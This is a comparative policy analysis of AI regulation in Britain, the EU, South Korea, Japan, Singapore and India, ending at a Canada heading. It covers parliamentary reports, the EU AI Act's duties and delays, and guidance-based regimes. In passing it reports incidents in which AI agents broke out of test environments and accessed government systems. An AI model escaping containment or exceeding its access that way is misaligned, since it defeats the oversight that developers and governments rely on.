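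They were in no hurry, however. They would legislate only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, they lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would keep to voluntary measures, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They also wanted any legislation to be targeted and not to unduly hold back innovation or competition.

Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they create a problem of evidence. Developers alone hold much of the information a minister would need to judge whether the conditions are met, such as how often containment fails. A government that cannot require companies to report incidents will struggle to show that voluntary reporting has failed. The conditions would have worked better if ministers had first obtained the power to demand information.

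Parliamentary committees were fairly content with the general approach in 2024. The Commons science committee, in its last report before that year's election, judged the sectoral approach right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the approach fell short. The main regulators had assured the committee that they were well placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. The committee still welcomed a government review of whether they needed new powers, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It also thought the £10 million ministers had found for regulators' AI skills was clearly too little. A Lords committee that studied large language models wanted a legal review of liability and new powers for some regulators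 to investigate and punish, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

### The frontier law that did not arrive

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government intends to propose. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, as saying that Labour would put Britain's voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and require the leading laboratories to release their safety data.

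The bill was meant to be narrow from the start. According to published evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The evidence criticises that choice because the bill would do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT, and nothing about regulators' shortages of skills and money. By then the public consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the following year.

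In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it. Most of the plan was about increasing growth through more computing power, better access to data and wider use of AI in public services. Clifford also advised the government to fund regulators' AI skills and require regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation. Ministers accepted the advice on skills, which improved the prospects of the sector-based system but did not address models that fall outside every sector.

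No bill on frontier AI appeared in 2025. When MPs debated AI safety that December, the minister's reply dwelt on new "AI growth zones" and computing power for researchers (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

Compulsory testing made no more progress. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a written question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that rules for the "vast majority" of AI systems should apply where people use them, and that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was there to gather evidence on the risks. The question was about a small class of dangerous systems, so an answer about the vast majority did not settle it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial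 Intelligence* records that when another MP asked a month later whether voluntary commitments were enough, the minister again pointed to the rules on use, and also to powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots within the law.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been in charge of the bill. Since 20 July Narayan has been Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attends Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed the promotion as a sign of AI's greater prominence in government, but the change did not produce a bill.

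On 14 September, after more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It described the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators each dealing with some harms and none coordinating the overall response. Its examples mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, including software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others in proportion to their risk.

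Ministers had still not settled how far any rules should go, or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham told the committee of MPs who chair the other select committees that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to secure this agreement through a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

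Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the G20 route depends on the United States and China. Waiting for an agreement before passing a domestic bill would therefore make the bill depend on two governments that Britain does not control.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed criticism of the British approach to advanced AI is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. The committee had opened its inquiry only five weeks earlier with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put that testimony directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its launch notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

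The MPs started by noting that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. They praised AISI, but noted that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs then listed ten gaps.

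| | Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| I | Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | The government has not defined how much risk from AI is too much |
| II | Access to models | No public body has a statutory power to obtain a model for testing |
| III | Verification | Nobody independent has to confirm a developer's safety claims |
| IV | Internal use, training and containment | Controls on what developers do before release are insufficient |
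| V | Evidence before release | A developer need not show that a model is safe before releasing it |
| VI | Incident reporting | Developers have no general duty to report serious AI incidents |
| VII | Power to stop | The authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment |
| VIII | Irreversible release | Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo, such as open weights |
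| IX | Liability and redress | People whom AI harms lack adequate ways to obtain a remedy |
| X | Whistleblowers | Employees who raise concerns have insufficient protection |

The first gap affects most of the others. A public body with the power to stop a model would need to know what level of danger justified using that power, and a company asked for safety evidence would need to know what it had to prove. Agreement will be hard to reach. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, explains that researchers still dispute which risks AI poses, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, should decide what level of danger is acceptable. At present, companies largely make that decision themselves.

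More money for sector regulators would help with some of these gaps. The FCA could, for example, do more to get redress for wrongly rejected borrowers. But more money could not close gaps II, IV, V and VIII, because these concern what a developer does before a bank or hospital has built anything on the model. Some of the most serious risks arise at that stage, where even excellent sector regulators would lack authority. This is the clearest evidence that the British problem goes beyond underfunding.

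The MPs proposed five approaches and thought that Britain might need all of them together:

- targeted laws and regulations for risks that are already known;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights that gives people protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

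Each approach has a weakness that another partly covers. Targeted rules are clear, but legislators can write them only for dangers they foresee. A general duty to prevent harm also applies to new dangers, much as British health and safety law makes employers responsible for their workers' safety without listing every possible accident, but a developer may find it hard to know in advance whether it has done enough. Digital rights help people harmed by a bad decision, but would not stop a model from escaping its test environment. Criminal law deters some people from misusing AI, but does nothing about accidents. A convention could apply to developers in several countries, but may take years to negotiate.

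The committee's central recommendation was that the government publish a clear strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws will work together. The 2021 document had left that question to a White Paper, which dealt mainly with existing laws. The MPs also wanted regulation to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, and they asked ministers to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI depends on.

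They presented the programme as a way to increase growth. Using estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), they calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and make the economy as much as £400 billion larger after ten years. They argued that this will not happen unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, have damaged that trust. Ministers made a similar argument in the White Paper and still do. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. The disagreement is over whether trust requires new legislation.

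### What kind of regulator

Critics of the British approach want different institutions. The mildest proposal is Lord Holmes's bill, first introduced in 2023, which would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor risks that affect the whole system. Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. The bank in the example above would still answer to the FCA and the ICO, but the AI Authority would be responsible for making sure their demands were consistent.

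The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants more than coordination between regulators. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator that sets policy, monitors performance and has "the teeth to ensure enforcement", in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A single regulator would clear up confusion about who is in charge and stop developers from relying on deployers to take the blame. But it would also bring back the problem that ministers identified in 2021, because the new body would need to understand lending, policing, recruitment and medicine, or share its work with the regulators who already do.

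A third option is to leave the regulation of AI uses with existing regulators and create a new regulator only for the most capable models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that this could even reduce the total burden of regulation, because one body could deal with a model's design once instead of several regulators each dealing with its consequences. Ritchie would begin by enforcing companies' existing commitments, including testing models before deployment and being open with government about the results. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is more cautious. It thinks a regulator for frontier AI may eventually be necessary, but notes disagreement over whether to create one soon or give ministers interim powers while the science of AI safety matures.

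PoliticsHome's article on the missing bill suggests putting AISI on a statutory footing and giving it regulatory powers. This would be quicker than creating a new body, which would take years to build the expertise AISI already has. But companies may show their unreleased models more readily to researchers than to an organisation that can punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says that AISI also keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, and is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. To reduce companies' reluctance to share models, AISI could keep testing while a separate body held the power to demand access and impose penalties, though companies would still know that the results might reach the enforcer.

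Of these designs, a regulator that covers only models fits the evidence best. The sector-based system has strengths for AI used to decide loans or read medical scans. Its weaknesses there come mostly from a lack of coordination, money and legal force, which Parliament could supply without replacing the system. Parliament has no equivalent system to improve for the developers of the most capable models.

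### Ministers' reasons for waiting

Defenders of the current system come from both main parties. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Holmes asked the government about the case for a bill covering all sectors. One peer who had served in the previous Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator and replied that existing regulators should adopt the principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. The peer expected AI to become one of the biggest drivers of growth "if we get it right".

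Labour ministers have relied more on the argument that national law has limits. In September the government rejected a proposed "kill switch", a legal mechanism for cutting off dangerous AI in an emergency. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Later that month Narayan urged countries to "harden and build defenses" instead, according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (2026). On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that dealing with the most advanced AI was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

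Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from training a model. The committee's MPs accept this and acknowledge that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But this limit is an argument against only some of the measures the MPs want. A duty to report incidents that affect Britain would be useful even if it could not stop a model, since the government would at least learn what had happened. Whistleblower protection would help staff who work in Britain, wherever their employer has its headquarters. A better route to compensation would help British victims when there is a British deployer to sue.

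Reynolds also argues on commercial grounds that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This is a serious concern for a country that wants its businesses to use AI, and a developer might well delay a British release if testing there were slow or unpredictable. But the risk depends heavily on the measure. A company is more likely to hold back a product over a months-long approval process than over a duty to report serious incidents.

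The government has yet to reconcile its domestic and international positions on testing. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, reports that on 30 November Burnham set out four principles for governing AI, including independent verification. Khan objected that "Principles are not laws." On 6 December Reynolds rejected mandatory outside testing before a model's public release. Ministers could defend both positions if they expect countries to adopt verification together, so that none loses access to models by acting alone. But British negotiators will be asking other governments to accept a principle that Britain has so far declined to make compulsory.

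## Passing one law for all AI: the European Union and South Korea

The EU and South Korea have each passed a single law covering all AI, including the general-purpose models that fall outside every British regulator's sector. Both laws impose two sets of duties. The first depends on how a system is used, so a hiring tool is subject to the same duties whether a firm built it from scratch or on top of a general-purpose model. The second depends on the model itself, and the developer must meet these duties before anyone knows which products will contain the model.

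### The classes in the EU's AI Act

The use track starts with a list of prohibited practices. The original eight include scoring people on their social behaviour and, with a few exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. A revision of the Act in July 2026 added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, puts the total at ten. The additions ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

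Many image generators could produce such pictures if their makers took no precautions, so legislators had to word the new bans carefully. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act, makes a provider liable if it intended the system for this material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer is liable only for using a system in order to make the material. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal.

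*High-risk* systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties on the use track. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, whose safety an outside body must already check. Others are high-risk because their purpose is on a list called Annex III. The list covers eight areas, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is not high-risk if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems*.

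Providers of some other systems have only *transparency* duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video. A spam filter falls into none of these classes, so its provider has almost no duties under the Act.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice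 explains how.

### A chapter added to an existing draft

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it classified AI by intended purpose. That suits a tool that reads scans or ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier. CSIS wrote that in 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". Parliament adopted its position that June, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

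Legislators kept the classes based on use and gave models a separate chapter. This was a compromise between classifying every general-purpose model as high-risk, because someone might use it for hiring or policing, and leaving all the duties with firms that cannot see how developers trained or tested their models. Much of the chapter is about getting information from developers to those firms.

### One model in a hiring decision

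Suppose an American developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A Spanish software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a Dutch logistics company uses the tool to decide whom to interview.

| Firm | Main duties | When they apply | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model; inform the software firm; have a copyright policy; summarise the training content | Since August 2025 | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
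| Software firm, the provider of the tool | Manage risks; use suitable data; keep technical documentation; build in logging and human oversight; monitor the tool after sale | From December 2027 | National authority |
| Logistics company, the deployer | Follow the instructions; assign a competent person to oversee the tool; keep logs for at least six months; inform applicants | From December 2027 | National authority |

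The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives almost this example and explains that the ranking is a primary input to the decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, draft guidelines also state that human involvement does not by itself change a system's class. A tool that only schedules interviews or confirms a lawyer's bar membership would be exempt. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the high-risk class because the employer does not control it.

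The software firm can assess its own tool, since biometric systems are the only ones on the Annex III list that may need an outside assessor. To assess it properly, the firm needs to know about the model inside, so the revised Act requires the firm and the model's developer to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help. This applies even to open-source general-purpose models, though it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

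Suppose the tool starts to rank women lower than equally qualified men. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the national authority. The software firm must then fix the tool. If the bias comes from the model, however, the firm depends on the developer's goodwill or their contract. The model chapter requires the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model to describe the model's limitations, but not to correct them.

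If the logistics company asks a general chatbot to rank the CVs instead of using the software firm, it takes on the provider's duties itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The chatbot's maker must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave an employer with the heaviest duties even though it knows the least about the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar problem in Britain.

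Uncertainty about these duties also affects firms that never meant to work in a high-risk area. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that one customer's modification can draw such a firm into that customer's compliance work. The paper recommends clearer limits on the original provider's duties.

### The AI Office and national authorities

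Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the 2026 revision gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. If the American developer sold its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, while a Dutch authority would still supervise the logistics company.

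Legislators left national authorities in charge where specialist supervisors already exist, even if the model and the system come from the same group. These cases include critical infrastructure, the courts, AI in regulated products, and certain systems from police forces and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

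This division means that 27 countries do not each have to find experts on the same model. It also makes enforcement depend heavily on one office's staff and budget. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

### The timetable and its revision

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also sets out the revised dates below.

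| Date | What begins to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the model duties | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
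| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. The package was projected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. Legislators argued that the added costs of applying the duties on the original date would have outweighed the benefits.

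Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council had expected to agree on the revision in April 2026 but were still arguing over the list of product-safety laws. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for hiring and the other listed uses would have begun. A company that had followed the original law had therefore done most of its preparation before it knew for certain that it had another 16 months.

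Legislators also made lasting changes. They moved AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements to machinery law, and the Commission must write equivalent safety rules under that law by August 2028. The Commission may relax some duties for other products if their own safety laws protect people equally well. More companies can use simplified documentation, and employers must now take measures to help staff learn about AI rather than ensure that they understand it.

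Rights groups warned that the proposed changes could weaken protections, as Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* notes. Parliament and the Council shared some of this concern. They restored certain obligations the Commission had wanted to drop and added the ban on sexual images, according to the University of Turku.

The 16-month delay can keep some systems outside the high-risk rules for longer than 16 months. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling copies of the same type. Most software changes often, so many tools will probably come under the rules eventually, but providers have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline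 of August 2030, but there is no final deadline for private employers' systems.

### South Korea's combined law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) describes the Act as the first attempt by any country to regulate and promote AI in a single legal framework, and connects it to the country's ambition to join the United States and China as a leading AI power. The Act provides for government support for research, training data and AI data centres. According to Cooley, it also establishes a National AI Committee chaired by the president, a policy centre to develop the industry and an institute for AI safety research.

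Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act's regulatory part has three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties.

- **High-impact AI**, the class based on use, requires a risk-management plan, human oversight, measures to protect users and records of how the company has done all this. The company must also be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible.
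- **High-performance AI**, the class based on training compute, requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what it has done.
- **Generative AI** requires companies to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces.

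The EU's duties for systemic-risk models already applied when, according to Asia News Network, South Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU duties had taken effect the previous August, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The two laws differ more on the hiring tool. South Korea also counts recruitment as a high-impact use, but its government has described high-impact AI as fully automated systems. If that reading holds, a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter could be exempt from the Korean duties but still high-risk in the EU.

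Penalties differ even more. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Park (2026). Companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A company that breaches the safety duties therefore faces a fine only if it ignores a corrective order from the ministry. In the EU, the AI Office can charge a company that defies it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

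Even the small Korean fines are on hold. The science ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would defer fines and investigations except in exceptional cases, according to the US International Trade Administration. The ministry could end the grace period as early as January 2027. It calls its approach "minimum regulation". IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the law took effect, predicted a grace period of several years and quoted official documents describing an intended "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

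### The Korean law's first months

On the law's first day, start-ups complained that its wording was vague and that compliance might hold them back, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports that the government planned a guidance platform and a support centre to help them. The Stimson Center concluded that many implementation problems remained after nearly 13 months of preparation, and questioned whether the law could keep pace with the technology.

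Almost no AI systems fell into the high-impact and high-performance classes at first, so for most Korean firms the law began as a set of transparency duties. Because investigations and fines were deferred, the first months provide very little evidence about whether the law makes AI safer or slows companies down. The start-ups' complaints are evidence of uncertainty, but nobody has yet measured the costs they feared.

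### Certainty and coverage against delay and ageing

The clearest advantage of a single law is its broad coverage. According to CSIS, no American state law covers as many models or as many kinds of risk and harm as the EU's rules do. In the hiring example, every firm from the developer to the employer has duties and a supervisor under such a law, whereas in Britain nobody supervises the model as a whole. Prabhakar and colleagues also credit the EU with a clear legal basis for rights and risk controls, but caution that the system depends on finished standards and capable institutions.

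Passing a single AI law has provided less legal certainty than one might expect. EU companies learned the final date for their main duties only days before the old date, and Korean companies did not fully understand the terms of a law already in force. The EU also still applies different rules to different sectors. Machinery is now covered by its own law, financial supervisors still oversee banks, and large platforms answer to the Commission under both the AI Act and the law on online services. British ministers predicted in 2021 that even a general law would need somebody to work out the details for each use, and the European experience supports that prediction.

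Slow standards delayed the EU's high-risk duties by a year or more, but its model duties began on time in August 2025. The model duties involve few companies and one supervisor, and developers could follow a code of practice that nearly 1,000 participants had helped to draft. The code appeared only three weeks before the duties began, but that was enough time. The high-risk duties needed formal standards and working authorities in every member state. South Korea avoided a similar delay by starting its duties on schedule and suspending the penalties. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but a firm that ignores the law faces little risk until the ministry investigates.

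Evidence on cost is weak on both sides. The €5 billion figure is a forecast for a package that also changes data-protection and cybersecurity rules, so it does not measure the cost of the AI Act itself. Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems have never applied, so no one can yet observe their costs or benefits.

There is better evidence that these laws quickly become outdated. The EU had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before it passed the Act, and new prohibitions within two years of the Act's entry into force. AI agents may require further changes. Prabhakar and colleagues find that existing policy instruments often do not directly address who authorises an agent's actions, who monitors them and who can intervene. But the EU completed its revision in about eight months, which is fast for legislation that needs the agreement of Parliament and the member states. The Commission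 can also update some details, including the compute threshold, without new legislation.

A government copying the two-track design could reduce the risk of delay by starting with the duties for AI models. It could then add the duties for each high-risk use once the standards and supervisors for that use were ready, so that a late standard for medical devices would not delay the rules for hiring.

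## Relying on guidance: Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia

Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia have mostly avoided creating new duties for AI companies. They publish guidance on building and using AI responsibly, and rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and fraud, to deal with the worst conduct. If a shop in Singapore leaks its customers' details through a chatbot, it may break data protection law even though no law specified how to test the chatbot. A government that creates no new duties does not have to wait for technical standards, as the EU did, or suspend its own fines, as South Korea did.

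Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia rely on guidance, much as Britain does with its five principles. The guidance in these five countries varies in legal basis and detail, and only some of it treats the most capable models separately.

| Country | Main instruments | Does it single out advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) and the national plan under it | The Act does not; the plan does, without defining it |
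| Singapore | Model frameworks for AI in general (2019), generative AI (2024) and agents (2026) | No, it divides AI by type rather than capability |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | No |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI (2023) and the 2026 strategy | The code covers "advanced generative AI systems" |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption and National AI Plan (both 2025) | No, although its abandoned guardrails would have |

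### Japan's law without fines

Japan passed a law to support its guidance. In December 2024 a government panel concluded that legal rules should cover only what the government could not expect companies to do voluntarily, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The panel worried that too much regulation would hold back innovation, but it wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information when something went seriously wrong.

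Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law has no monetary penalties, as the title of White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* goes on to point out. The English text, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains these provisions on companies:

- Under Article 7, companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
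- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to study AI trends and cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then to give companies guidance or advice.
- Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole Cabinet, ask companies for help when it finds this particularly necessary.

The Act does not say what happens to a company that refuses to comply with Article 7, despite the article's strict wording. Prabhakar and colleagues count public disclosure among the law's tools, and naming an uncooperative company could embarrass it. However, no article mentions naming companies, so the government would probably have to treat it as one of the "other necessary measures" that Article 16 allows.

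An early case showed how little the government could do under the Act. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X, to make fake sexual images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X to fix the problem immediately. X had not replied by 16 January, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), and the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said the government would examine every option, including legal measures. Bernama reported that the next step under the Act was to issue guidance. X could have ignored that too without facing a penalty.

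### How Japan's plan and law fit together

Article 18 of the Japanese Act requires the government to have a national AI strategy, called the AI Basic Plan, and the Prime Minister to seek Cabinet approval for it. In most countries, ministers can publish or drop such a strategy as they like. The Cabinet approved the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) followed in July, less than seven months later, because AI agents had spread so quickly. The government now intends to revise the plan about once a year.

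The plan sets out how ministries should use the law. For example, the Cabinet Office should carry out its Article 16 studies in a "more agile manner" and keep reviewing the Act as "highly capable frontier AI" emerges. The plan also lists the ministries responsible for each measure, so readers can see who is accountable if it isn't carried out.

Most of the plan is about using and building AI. Japan wants to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and is making a generative AI service available to 180,000 government employees. Frontier AI comes up mainly in connection with security. Under the plan, Japan's AI Safety Institute would evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security, and the government would use them to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. A draft of the first plan would have doubled the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese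 government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The second plan does not define frontier AI, which matters little as long as no company's duties depend on the term.

Japan uses penalties elsewhere. A 2026 amendment to its personal information law lets organisations pass on personal data without people's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The amendment also penalises breaches of the obligations that come with this exemption. The government was thus willing to set penalties for companies when it gave them something valuable in return.

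### Singapore's detailed frameworks

Singapore has no general AI law, but it publishes practical guidance. The government released its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and one for generative AI in 2024. The 2024 framework suggests that developers disclose a model's training data, test results and known risks in a standard form, like a food label. Singapore also offers free testing software, AI Verify, that companies can use to check some of their claims about a system.

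In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind the earlier frameworks, added one for AI agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help users use it responsibly. For example, a travel company that wants an agent to handle refunds might give it access to bookings but not to staff records, and require an employee to approve any refund above S$500. The company would also test the agent on difficult requests before launch, keep logs afterwards, and tell customers they are dealing with a machine.

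This is much more specific than most legislation, and Singapore published it while EU legislators were still negotiating over when their rules for hiring tools should begin. The framework gives the same advice for an agent built on a small model as for one built on a frontier model. That makes sense for the refund agent, whose dangers come mostly from its access to money, but it is less helpful for a model that could plan a cyberattack for anyone who asked.

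Prabhakar and colleagues, who cover policy up to 15 August 2026, still describe Singapore's governance tools as nonbinding. The government does legislate when it sees a particular danger. In October 2024, for example, Parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns.

### India's guidelines

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover many of the risks. The guidelines list loss of control over AI as a risk, but they do not set a compute threshold or place specific duties on developers of the most capable models.

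Much of the document is about institutions. It proposes a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a committee of experts to advise it, and a safety institute to test systems and study risks. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, so that officials could see which harms occur in India and make rules for those. Collecting evidence before making rules is sensible, but the database depends on companies reporting their own failures, which they have little reason to do unless someone requires it or protects them from the consequences.

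The ministry had already seen an informal instruction go wrong. In March 2024 it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, lawyers doubted that the advisory had any legal force, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Governments can correct guidance quickly, but in this case companies spent two weeks not knowing whether they needed permission.

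India has since made narrower binding rules, which have required online platforms to label AI-generated content since February 2026. In their August 2026 comparison, Prabhakar and colleagues describe India's wider governance structure as still "evolving".

### Canada's lapsed bill

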